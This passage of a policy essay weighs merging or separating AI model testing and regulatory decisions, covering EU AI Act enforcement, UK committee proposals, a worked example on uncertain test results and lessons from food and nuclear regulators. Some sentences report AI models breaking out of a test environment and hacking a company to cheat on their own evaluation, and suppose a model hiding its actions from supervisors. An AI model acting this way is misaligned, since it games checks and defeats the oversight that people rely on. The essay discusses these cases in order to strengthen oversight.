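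The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to run the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets outside software query the model) or other technical means, and it can also request access to source code. It must tell the developer the legal basis and reasons for the request, the deadline and the possible fines. These arrangements partly separate testing from deciding, since people outside the Commission can warn of risks and run the tests while the Commission keeps the decision.

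*Article 93* lets the European Commission, after an evaluation, request that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case without further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law.

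The Commission can order risk reduction only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. This is the closest link between a test and a decision in the Act, and it is also where inductive risk arises. The Act doesn't say how much evidence makes a concern substantiated, so the Commission has to settle that while also deciding what to do. The EU has given the body that tests models the power to intervene, but it hasn't set up a licensing system, so developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model.

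The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus package. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the package postpones the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no changes to Article 92, which contains the evaluation power. The enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned.

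### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Three weeks later, on 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. By early December there was no public sign of an evaluation under Article 92, a requested measure or a fine.

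Four months is not long. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, under which the Commission opened a formal case against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Staffing is a bigger worry. The unit that will use the new powers has 36 people, about a third the size of AISI's technical staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The argument that a merger keeps expertise where it is used is weaker if the merged body has few experts.

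According to Stan, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to a report in the Chinese financial press, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Office's enforcement powers were still days away from taking effect, but a power to demand information is of little use if the Office doesn't know that an incident has happened.

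The Commission has said that it will place more trust in companies that sign its voluntary code of practice, and that others can expect more requests, and more detailed ones. A regulator can therefore reward companies for openness. It is still unknown whether companies will volunteer bad news to an organisation that can fine them, but the first evaluations should provide some evidence.

### British proposals to merge or link the two jobs

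The Ada Lovelace Institute began its 2024 case for new powers with the weaknesses of the tests. It had spoken to dozens of people working on AI evaluation in companies, universities and civil society, and to experts on safety in sectors such as pharmaceuticals. It concluded that evaluations were useful for exploring what a model can do but couldn't establish that products built on it were safe. Developers can game a test by training a model on the questions. Testers who can only send prompts through an API can't see what data went into the model. The institute argued above all that safety depends on where and how people use a system, so a test of GPT-4 shows little about the safety of an app built on it.

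It therefore wanted AISI to work with sector regulators to test particular products in the settings where people use them. It also wanted laws to compel companies to hand over models, training data and documentation, and to let both AISI and the sector regulators block a release. It expected this to be expensive, noting that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and said that fees on industry might have to cover part of the bill.

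This proposal would partly merge the two jobs, because AISI would gain the power to block models it had tested. In hospitals or banks, it would only link them, with AISI helping to develop tests that the sector regulator could act on. The institute later left more of this open. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) lists, among its tests for a future AI bill, who decides what "safe AI" means and what powers regulators would have to intervene.

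The institute's comparison with medicines is helpful, but it went too far in claiming that testing is "only meaningful" with the power to approve products before they reach the market. Companies and users can act on a published warning without any regulator. An approval system shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A drug company has to show that its product works and is safe enough, so an inconclusive trial keeps the drug off the market, whereas an inconclusive AISI evaluation leaves the developer free to release the model. If AI evaluations are inconclusive as often as the institute thinks, strict approval rules would block many products. That may be acceptable for hospital diagnostic tools, but it is harder to defend for every general-purpose model.

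In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026), of the University of Leeds, make a stronger claim about a much narrower area. They argue that police forces have no reliable way to check general-purpose AI. A force can measure the error rate of a facial recognition tool, but not that of a model that summarises witness statements, because a summary can mislead by leaving something out even when every sentence in it is true. Asking an officer to check the summary doesn't solve this, because a proper check means reading the statements, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

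Relins and Birks recommend pausing operational use of such models in policing until there is enough evidence about how they behave in particular police tasks. A new independent body would produce the evidence and determine "when it is sufficient". It would decide which uses to allow and on what conditions, require new evaluations when a model changes, and suspend permission if the old evidence no longer applied. This would fully merge testing and deciding, and the body's central power would be the one Rudner wrote about. Relins and Birks say that no jurisdiction yet has such a body.

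Their main practical reason is that people who can evaluate these systems are too scarce to spread across many police forces. They also want the body to be independent of government, because ministers have staked political capital on savings from AI. They recognise that such a body might become the only one able to judge its own evaluations, so they would require it to publish its methods, findings and reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to challenge them.

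Publication would help, but it wouldn't remove every bad incentive. A body that gathers evidence and decides when there is enough can always ask for another study, and it is more likely to do so if it would be blamed for a failure but not for a delay. Parliament could reduce the problem by setting deadlines or defining in law what counts as sufficient evidence. The proposal is also easier to justify than a similar power over all frontier models, because police forces are public bodies and the state can tell them which tools to use without deciding what everyone else may buy.

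The broadest of the British proposals came in September 2026 from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. The committee said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that regulators can't test AI systems before release or stop the release of those that pose unacceptable risks. It called for a single independent oversight body, established by law, to monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing.

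Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, adds that this regulator could pull systems off the market and that systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. The committee would also ban the development of very powerful AI that risked widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control.

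This would create a strong decision-maker, but it wouldn't clearly merge testing with deciding. The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), treats the new regulator and AISI under separate headings, and its summary calls for a new regulator without proposing that AISI become one. The summary also doesn't specify who would carry out the tests needed for prior approval. If AISI did, testing and deciding would be linked, but if the regulator built its own laboratory, it would merge them and compete with AISI for staff.

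The AI minister had defended the existing arrangement to the committee, saying in evidence published by UK Parliament that AISI "complements the regulatory regimes" already in place. The government had two months to answer the report. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments. On 18 November, a few days after the deadline, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own report, which also called for new powers over frontier models.

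## The case for a separate evaluator serving a regulator with legal powers

A government can leave its testers where they are and create a separate regulator with the power to demand access to a model, set a threshold and stop a release. The testers report their results to the regulator, which can act on them but doesn't run the tests itself. Most of the case for an independent adviser still applies, but not the argument for waiting to regulate.

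The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, comes close to this position in *Guardrails for growth*. Its inquiry began on 13 October 2026 with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). At the same session, the MPs heard from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, partly about how the companies work with AISI, and then from AISI itself. The committee published its report five weeks later.

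### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that, under voluntary cooperation, a company can refuse to show AISI a new model until it is on the market, or keep an incident secret. Nobody has to act if AISI judges a model to be less safe than its developer does. Better testing might improve access a little, since companies value good feedback, but it can't help when AISI and a company have both finished their tests and still disagree.

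The committee lists ten gaps. For each gap, the table adds an example of how a regulator (or Parliament) and an evaluator could divide the work of closing it. The committee did not propose these divisions.

| Gap | Work for the regulator or Parliament | Work for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Set the threshold and a rule for unclear results | Design the test and explain what a score means |
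| Statutory powers for model access | Order a developer to open a model to testers | Specify the access each test needs |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Make developers submit their claims for checking | Repeat the developers' tests |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Set conditions for using unreleased models | Test whether a model can escape its containment |
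| Safety evidence before release | Decide how much evidence is enough | Look for flaws in the evidence |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Require reports and punish concealment | Find the cause and check other models for it |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Use the power and defend it on appeal | Supply findings and their margin of error |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Set a stricter standard for publishing a model's weights | Test whether users can remove the safeguards |
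| Liability and redress | Decide who pays for harm | Give evidence on what caused it |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protect them in law | Check their technical claims |

Most of these gaps concern powers and duties, so more staff at AISI alone would not close them. The gaps also depend on one another. A power to halt deployment is hard to use fairly without a threshold, and a duty to supply safety evidence achieves little if nobody has the authority to find that evidence inadequate.

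The gap on internal use matters more than it did when AISI opened. Companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. A regulator that can only stop releases would act too late. It would also be too late to stop a model whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall them. The committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights.

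The Joint Committee on Human Rights supports the committee's position on liability. It found that developers have far too much freedom to pass responsibility to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. Those users often know less about the risks and have less money to deal with them.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Splitting the work between an evaluator and a regulator would not remove this limit. Britain could make safety evidence a condition of selling a model to British customers, but it would struggle to inspect a training run in California. Controls on training and internal use, which may be the most urgent, are therefore the hardest for Britain to impose alone. The committee wants an international convention, along with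 targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights and criminal penalties for misuse. It thinks none of these five approaches would be enough by itself.

### Reasons to keep AISI out of the regulator

The committee credits AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants the government to protect and strengthen both. Both are reasons not to turn AISI into an enforcement agency, which could make companies less open and recruitment harder. That could put at risk AISI's pre-release testing of models, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes AISI as also keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, while "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

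The committee also argues on democratic grounds that the government should decide which risks are acceptable. ControlAI would instead have AISI set and enforce the standards itself. This avoids a handover between evaluator and regulator, but it leaves that political choice to the testers unless Parliament makes it.

A legal right of access is in some tension with protecting voluntary cooperation, but the two can coexist if the regulator holds the legal power and uses it only after a company has refused AISI access. AISI would never have to threaten anyone, and a company that expected a formal order if it refused would have a good reason to agree informally.

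This works well for access but less well for candour. A company that notices its new model hiding its actions from its supervisors might tell AISI in confidence if AISI promised not to pass the information on. But a regulator deciding on release would need to know this. If AISI passes it on, companies will learn to say less, and if it doesn't, the regulator may approve a model that its own adviser believes is dangerous. For a danger this serious, it seems better to require disclosure by law, even if companies then share somewhat less informally, and to keep confidentiality for trade secrets and early research.

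A new regulator would also take time to set up. The Tony Blair Institute describes a debate over whether to create one soon or leave it to a later bill and possibly give ministers interim powers. A minister could start work almost at once, with AISI as adviser, but might also be trying to persuade the companies they regulate to invest in Britain, so interim powers would need an expiry date.

### The government's response so far

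By early December 2026 the government had not formally replied to the committee. Departments normally have two months, which would mean mid-January.

In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered by stressing AISI's commitment to "rigorous, scientific research". Burnham went further on 30 November 2026, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other committees. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, published the exchange.

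In the transcript from *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister set out four principles: human control over AI at every level, openness about risks with rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification, and AI as a force for good. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Byrne told him that the principles echoed the committee's report, and they clearly do on incident reporting and verification.

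They don't settle who could compel a company to comply. The Prime Minister's Office said that Burnham had offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline. It also announced another £500 million for purposes that include testing frontier AI and defending public services against cyber-attacks. The money can pay for more tests, but it doesn't require companies to act on the results. AISI is also due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, so this advisory body may end up drafting rules that a future regulator enforces.

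Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's publication about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that his principles drew on conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. A company can have good reasons to keep such details from the public. A regulator with a right to the full text could check those reasons, but an evaluator that depends on the company's permission can only decide whether to publish the rest.

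### Which tests the state should run itself

A regulator needs reliable results, but a public body doesn't have to produce all of them. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked at nine mostly American systems of safety and financial checks, including aircraft certification, approval of medical software, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and audits of company accounts.

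An audit involves developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies took on more of this work where the possible harm to outsiders was large, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, or it was expensive to check a company's claims. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved at every step. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and public bodies only checked the auditors.

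Stein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings, such as its weights. Under public supervision, private auditors could do more of the checks on a company's management and security, and more of the tests that only involve sending prompts and reading the answers. In Britain, AISI would then use its scarce specialists to test, for example, a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, while a private firm would check whether a company follows its own incident procedure.

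The study is better evidence of what governments do than of what works. Stein and colleagues didn't measure whether the nine systems prevented harm, and they caution that they haven't shown cause and effect. Governments may take over the most dangerous checks because public testers do them better, or because ministers expect to be blamed for a disaster. Still, the reasoning is sensible, because a private auditor that wants repeat business from a developer has a reason to please it. That matters most where a missed danger could kill people who never used the product.

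Stein and colleagues don't settle which public body should do the judging. They use "public body" for whichever government institution is mainly responsible for auditing, whether it writes the rules or runs the tests. But they advise safety institutes to run the critical audits and review audits done by others, and regulators to guarantee access, link audit results to enforcement and help fund the work, partly from industry fees. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of auditing staff.

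### American proposals

A June 2026 bill would write into law the American evaluation body, which works through voluntary agreements. A statute can protect an evaluator from a change of government without giving anyone the power to compel a developer, so that protection and that power need to be considered separately.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders that September to ask for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, and for mandatory, independent audits of models. Independent auditors would therefore test models, the government would decide what standard the models must meet, and federal law would compel companies to take part. States could add stricter rules. The groups don't specify whether the auditors should work for the government or which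 agency should enforce the standards, so Congress could meet their demands with one body or two.

The groups also want evaluations to cover AI development, not only finished models. Power over a model's release wouldn't be enough for that. Congress would have to let auditors in while a company was still training a model, and give an agency the power to pause training. Congress should also keep developers from choosing their own auditors, since they could avoid strict ones.

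### From three successes in ten runs to a decision

Suppose Parliament has created a regulator that can stop the release of a model that is too good at a dangerous task. The task is to take over a simulated water company's control system without human help, and the regulator has set the threshold at a 20% success rate. AISI tests a new model on the task ten times, and it succeeds three times.

The observed rate of 30% is above the threshold, but ten runs is a very small sample. The 95% interval, a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would succeed in at least three of ten runs about a third of the time.

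AISI can report the count and the interval. It should also report the test conditions, such as which tools the model had, how long it had, whether its safeguards were on, and how the testers counted doubtful runs. It can also estimate the probability that the true rate is above 20%. If the testers start by assuming that every possible rate is equally likely, that probability is about 84%. Testers who expected a low rate, perhaps because an earlier version always failed, would give a lower figure.

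AISI can't report whether the model has crossed the threshold, because "20%" doesn't say what to do when the result is uncertain. The regulator has to supply a rule for that, preferably before the test. It has at least three options:

- Act on the best estimate. The estimate is 30%, so the regulator stops the release.
- Require proof of danger, and stop the release only if the whole interval is above 20%. The interval starts at 7%, so the release goes ahead.
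- Require proof of safety, and allow the release only if the whole interval is below 20%. The interval reaches 65%, so the regulator stops the release.

The data are the same whichever rule is used. The right rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm, which is the problem of inductive risk. The regulator should choose the rule because the public bears the consequences of both mistakes.

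The number of runs can matter as much as the rule. If the regulator requires proof of safety, no model can pass a ten-run test. Even with no successes, the upper end of the interval would be 31%, and bringing it below 20% would take 17 runs without a success. If the regulator requires proof of danger, a model would have to succeed six times in ten before anyone could stop it. An evaluator that chooses the number of runs by itself might therefore decide the outcome unintentionally, so the regulator should approve that number in advance.

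More runs will often help. If the model succeeded 30 times in 100, the interval would shrink to about 21% to 40%, and all three rules would stop the release. If it succeeded 20 times in 100, the interval would be about 13% to 29%, and the rules would still disagree. Some models will be so close to the threshold that no affordable number of runs can show which side they are on.

The regulator should have the power to order more runs, because it can also make the company keep the model available and postpone the release. AISI and the company should both be able to request more runs, but nobody should be able to keep requesting them until they get the answer they want. If the company could demand ten new runs after every bad result, and a batch with no more than one success counted as a pass, a model with a true success rate of 30% would have a better than even chance of passing within five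 batches. The regulator can prevent this by announcing beforehand that an unclear first batch leads to exactly 90 more runs, and that all 100 count.

Suppose the company disagrees. It ran the same task 50 times, and the model succeeded only four times, a rate of 8% with an interval of about 2% to 19%. By the company's figures, the model is safely below the threshold.

Chance might explain the difference. If the true rate was the same in both tests, AISI's ten runs would include at least three of the seven successes about 8% of the time. But the two teams may also have tested the model under different conditions. For example, the company may have left the safeguards on and given the model an hour, while AISI removed them and gave it a day. AISI can check by repeating the company's test.

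If the conditions explain the gap, both results may be right, and averaging them would be a mistake. The regulator has to decide which conditions the threshold was meant to cover. AISI's figure is more relevant if the concern is criminals stealing the weights and removing the safeguards, while the company's may be more relevant if the concern is ordinary customers. The company should then be able to appeal to a court or tribunal, with a short limit on how long the release stays on hold. In Britain today, the company itself would decide what to do about the same disagreement.

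### Delay, blame and expertise

Each step in this example is reasonable, but together they could take months. AISI has to write its report, the regulator has to understand it, the company has to comment, and a second round of tests may follow. If the model stays off the market meanwhile, people who would have used it to repair software have to wait, and if it stays on the market, the decision may come after the damage. In the exchange that Byrne published, Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, so even a few weeks' delay could matter in both cases.

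A law could reduce the delay by making certain AISI findings trigger an automatic hold, which would lapse unless the regulator confirmed it within, say, two weeks. This would be worthwhile for the most serious dangers, but it would let AISI's testers stop a release for two weeks, so testing and deciding would no longer be fully separate.

Two bodies can also blame each other. Suppose AISI writes that its ten runs were "inconclusive", the regulator takes this to mean that there is no evidence of danger, and the model is later used to attack a real water company. AISI can say that it reported three successes, and the regulator can say that its expert adviser didn't warn it. Publishing the advice and the decision together would make it harder to shift blame, particularly if the regulator had to give reasons whenever it departed from the advice. AISI should also have to answer a set question,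 such as how likely it thinks the true rate is to exceed the threshold, so that it can't just answer "inconclusive".

The hardest weakness to fix is that the regulator may know too little to question its adviser. In the water company case, the regulator's staff wouldn't need to know how to build the test, but they would need to ask why AISI stopped at ten runs, whether the safeguards were on, and what happened to the doubtful runs. A small team could do this, but the regulator would be recruiting from the same small group of people as AISI and the companies. Stein and colleagues advise safety institutes to build their expertise by carrying out audits, and a regulator that never runs tests can't learn this way. It could borrow staff from AISI for a year or two at a time, and pay a private evaluator to repeat a sample of AISI's tests.

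It would be fairly easy to see whether the separation was working. A competent regulator should sometimes send a report back, order a different test or reach a conclusion that AISI didn't expect. If it has done none of these things after several years, AISI is probably making the regulator's decisions in practice, without the usual duties to consult, give reasons and face appeals.

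## Does the power to decide distort the science? Evidence from food, nuclear and air safety

Supporters of separation predict that testers who also make regulatory decisions will skew their findings to protect those decisions, while those who favor merging the two roles expect separate advisers to be slow or their findings to be ignored. AI evaluation is too new to test either prediction, but governments have tried both designs in food, nuclear power and aviation, and some switched after an accident or a scandal. These changes were not controlled experiments, but they help to show whether past failures came from combining assessment with decisions or from something else.

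### BSE and the British agriculture ministry

British government vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both the farming industry and the safety of its products, and the ministry's own laboratory did the early research. In 1988 ministers asked a small committee of outside scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, to assess the danger. The committee reported in 1989 that the risk to people appeared remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, and the human form of the disease has killed more than 170 people in Britain.

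The BSE Inquiry, chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. Some of its findings are what supporters of separation would expect. In the first half of 1987 the ministry restricted information about the new disease, partly because officials worried about exports. Ministers and officials later cited the Southwood report as if it were conclusive, and omitted the report's warning that it might be wrong.

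But the inquiry did not conclude that the government had lied, or that the ministry had a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Most officials believed their own reassurances. The inquiry also criticised the government for sometimes waiting for outside scientists when it could have reached a better decision sooner by itself. Ministers were more cautious than their advisers on one important point. The Southwood committee wanted certain cattle offal kept out of baby food, but ministers banned the riskiest offal from all human food in November 1989. Slaughterhouses followed the ban poorly.

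BSE is weaker evidence for separation than people often assume, because the scientists who called the risk remote had no power to make the decisions. Much of the distortion came afterwards, when a ministry with an interest in beef sales presented their provisional judgement as a guarantee.

Britain and the EU drew different lessons from it. In 2000, Britain opened the Food Standards Agency, which took over food safety from the farming ministry but still combined scientific assessment, policy advice and much of the enforcement. The EU created a body that assesses risks but cannot decide what to do about them.

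### The European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) opened in 2002. According to Food Safety News' *Risk assessment vs risk management* (2014), the official reason for its design is that EU law separates risk assessment from risk management to make clear "the distinction between science and politics".

For example, EFSA reported in July 2023 that it had found no critical areas of concern with the weedkiller glyphosate, though it listed gaps in the data. The European Commission proposed to renew glyphosate's approval. The member states twice failed to reach the majority needed to accept or reject the proposal, and the Commission then renewed the approval for ten years. Many people disliked the outcome, but anyone could tell the scientific advice apart from the decision and see who had made the decision.

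Supporters of separating evaluation from regulatory decisions want the separation to be even stricter. European Scientist's *Fakebook science and democracy* quotes a report that calls strict separation "internationally recognised as best practice" because it prevents real or perceived political influence and shows who is accountable.

Critics reply that EFSA makes political choices of its own and presents them as science. In slides published for a meeting in Brussels, ENSSER (2026), a network of scientists critical of EU risk assessment, cites EFSA's 2013 review of studies on the sweetener aspartame. By the critics' count, EFSA treated 62 of the 81 studies that did not indicate harm as reliable, and none of the 73 that did.

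Chance cannot explain a gap that large. The worrying studies may have been worse, for example because they used fewer animals or poorer controls. Or the reviewers may have looked harder for flaws in results they did not expect. The totals alone can't show which explanation is right. EFSA could find out by giving new reviewers the methods sections without the results and checking whether they rate the same studies as unreliable.

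If the second explanation is right, a body with no power to decide has still produced a one-sided assessment. Separation removes one reason to slant a result, the wish to protect one's own decision, but it doesn't change scientists' prior beliefs or a shared habit of treating a missed danger as a smaller mistake than a false alarm.

ENSSER proposes that accountable decision-makers choose the assumptions that frame EFSA's assessments. Before EFSA looks at a product, the European Commission would decide, for example, what counts as a relevant harm and how much evidence of harm is enough. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, calls such choices risk assessment policy.

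Industry also thinks the Commission is too little involved in the science, but for a different reason. The critics in ENSSER think EFSA is too easy on products, while the companies want faster approvals. In a letter to the Commission published by Euroseeds (2025), the seed trade's association, industry asks for a Commission that "actively guides and contextualizes risk evaluation". The Commission could satisfy the ENSSER critics without harming EFSA's independence by setting general assumptions in advance, but steering the assessment of a particular product could bring back the problem that the EU created EFSA to solve.

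The EU has kept scientific assessment separate from regulatory decisions but has changed the rules on evidence. A 2019 regulation requires companies to notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application, which makes it harder to omit unfavorable ones unnoticed. It also made far more of the evidence public. Speed remains a concern, and EFSA (2026) lists it among three priorities for changing how the agency works.

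Judging EFSA's performance is difficult for the same reason as judging a sweetener, because many of the people who know it well also want something from it. EFSA's management board sets the terms of its regular outside evaluation in agreement with the Commission, according to the EFSA (2018) evaluation report. The Commission also ran its own review, covering 2017 to 2024. The consultation drew 188 responses, including 59 from industry and 48 from public authorities, according to Food Safety News' *EFSA's biological hazards work backed in survey* (2025). Most of the respondents who dealt directly with EFSA did so as risk managers or applicants.

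### Why American scientists advised against separate organisations

The United States debated this two decades before EFSA opened. After disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress asked whether to take risk assessment away from the agencies that regulate chemicals. A House bill would have created a panel of 15 full-time scientists whose assessments would bind the agencies. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, preferred a panel of 15 part-time scientists whose findings would be advisory.

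The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) rejected both. It is the source most often cited for the distinction between risk assessment and risk management, and its first recommendation was that agencies keep a clear *conceptual* distinction between the two. If people suspect that the cost of a ban has influenced the reading of a rat study, they will trust neither the study nor the ban. But the report advised against creating a separate organisation to prevent this, although readers sometimes take it as an argument for separate institutions.

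Part of its reasoning was empirical. American agencies had already tried several degrees of separation:

| Agency or programme | Who assessed the risk in the years before 1983 |
|---|---|
| Workplace safety regulator (OSHA), early 1970s | A separate research institute, for some substances |
| Environmental Protection Agency, many programmes | A research office under a different senior official |
| Food and Drug Administration, Bureau of Foods | A separate office inside the same bureau |
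| Workplace safety regulator, from 1976 | The same directorate that drafted the first policy options |

The committee compared these arrangements and found no clear evidence that policy had influenced the science less where the separation was greater. No structure stood out as producing better assessments. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it isn't strong. The committee admitted that it had few data and no accepted criteria for judging an agency's practice, and that it relied heavily on its members' experience. It could therefore easily have missed a moderate effect.

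The committee also argued that assessors need to know which options a regulator is considering, since the risk that remains after a partial ban differs from the risk after a full one. Regulators need to ask assessors how good the evidence is and which assumptions the answer depends on. Two organisations may have different priorities, so the assessment a regulator needs most may arrive late. The committee had seen these problems where assessors and regulators worked for different bodies. It also mentioned a worry that an agency that stops doing assessments will lose the staff who can understand them, but it had not seen this happen.

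Its deepest objection resembled later philosophical work on inductive risk. Assessors constantly fill gaps in the evidence, for example when they use the effect of a large dose on rats to estimate the danger of a small dose to people. Each time, they can lean towards caution or away from it. A separate organisation would be making those choices, and the committee pointed out that the organisation "would then have to become politically accountable" for them.

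The committee recommended procedures instead. Before deciding whether to regulate an important hazard, an agency should publish a written assessment that distinguishes its scientific basis from its policy basis. Agencies should agree on general guidelines for filling gaps in the evidence, so that nobody can choose whichever method suits them for a particular chemical. A panel of independent scientists should review each assessment before the agency announces what it intends to do, because by the time of the announcement the agency has in practice decided. The panel should also review decisions *not* to regulate, which otherwise tend to escape scrutiny.

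One case the committee studied suggests that regulators can share a scientific assessment and still adopt different policies. Scientists from several agencies assessed formaldehyde together, and other scientists accepted their work, but the agencies did not all take the same action. Differences between regulators' decisions are therefore poor evidence that someone has distorted the science.

### France merges its nuclear experts into the regulator

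France long separated nuclear safety evaluation from regulatory decisions, as Britain might do for AI by adding a regulator alongside AISI. The Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), founded in 2001, examined safety cases and did research, and the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN), independent since 2006, made the decisions. A history by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, traces this system to the Chernobyl accident and the health scandals of the 1990s. If the operator EDF wanted to keep an old reactor running, IRSN's engineers studied the file and published an opinion, which ASN did not have to follow.

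A law of May 2024 merged the two bodies, except for a few of IRSN's activities, into the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ASNR) from 1 January 2025. The new body brought together 1,600 IRSN employees and 500 ASN officials, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale. The same record describes the law's basic aim as preventing accidents more than merging budgets and administrations. According to its title, the law was also meant to meet the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry. France planned new reactors, and supporters of the merger expected a single body to handle the extra work with less duplication.

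Opponents of the merger thought France was giving up a safeguard. CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN*, a paper by one of the largest French trade union confederations, argues that the decision-maker should not control the risk assessment that precedes a decision, and that other countries recognise this principle. The union had its members' jobs to consider, but its argument does not depend on them. Before the merger, an IRSN opinion was a public document from a separate organisation, even when ASN overruled it. Within a single authority, a manager can settle such a disagreement before anything is published.

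Parliament tried to answer this objection by requiring the new authority to distinguish between the staff who produce expert assessments and those who prepare decisions. France has therefore moved from separate organisations to separate teams within one organisation, an arrangement similar to the one the American committee found at the Bureau of Foods.

Most of the evidence so far on the merged body's performance comes from the body itself. ASNR's *Rapport annuel sur l'état de la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection* (2026) calls the authority fully operational after its first year. Its director general writes that the work of the two old bodies continued without interruption and that the reorganisation will continue in 2026. Assemblée nationale (2025) records that the authority also had to give parliament a review of the reform by July 2025.

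The merger evidently didn't stop the work, though there was a real danger that it would. It is much too early to know how it affected the science, and the absence of an accident proves little, because serious nuclear accidents are rare under any arrangement. A better measure would be how often the published expert view and the final decision differ, before and after 2025. If such disagreements almost disappear, either the two groups now understand each other better or the experts have learned to leave out views that might conflict with the decision. Interviews with former staff might help show which.

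### Japan separates promotion from regulation

At the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, received technical expertise from a separate body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES). Regulation still failed, and *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (Katsuta and Suzuki, 2020) names that failure as one of the main causes of the accident.

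The agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Parliament created a new, more independent regulator in 2012. The founding act, as translated by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012), identifies "a single government organization" acting as both promoter and regulator as a problem. Japan then moved its technical experts closer to the decisions. The new authority absorbed JNES on 1 March 2014, gaining 384 staff for a total of around 1,000, according to The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014). The authority's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, said the accident had taught the country how much regulators need expertise.

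The merger was also meant to help the authority process its many applications to restart reactors, and World Nuclear News' *More manpower for Japanese regulator* (2014) reported that it now had more resources to do so. But The Japan Times' *Bill to bolster NRA moves forward* (2013) noted that many of the JNES staff had worked for companies that build nuclear plants, and that more than half were 50 or older. The merger therefore didn't give the authority a new generation of independent experts, and it couldn't remove any loyalties or assumptions that staff brought from earlier jobs.

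In November 2024 the merged authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first such refusal under the post-Fukushima rules, and the decision put the burden of proof on the operator. One refusal in a decade counts against the idea that a body responsible for decisions will always find a reason to approve, but it doesn't show that all the approvals were sound.

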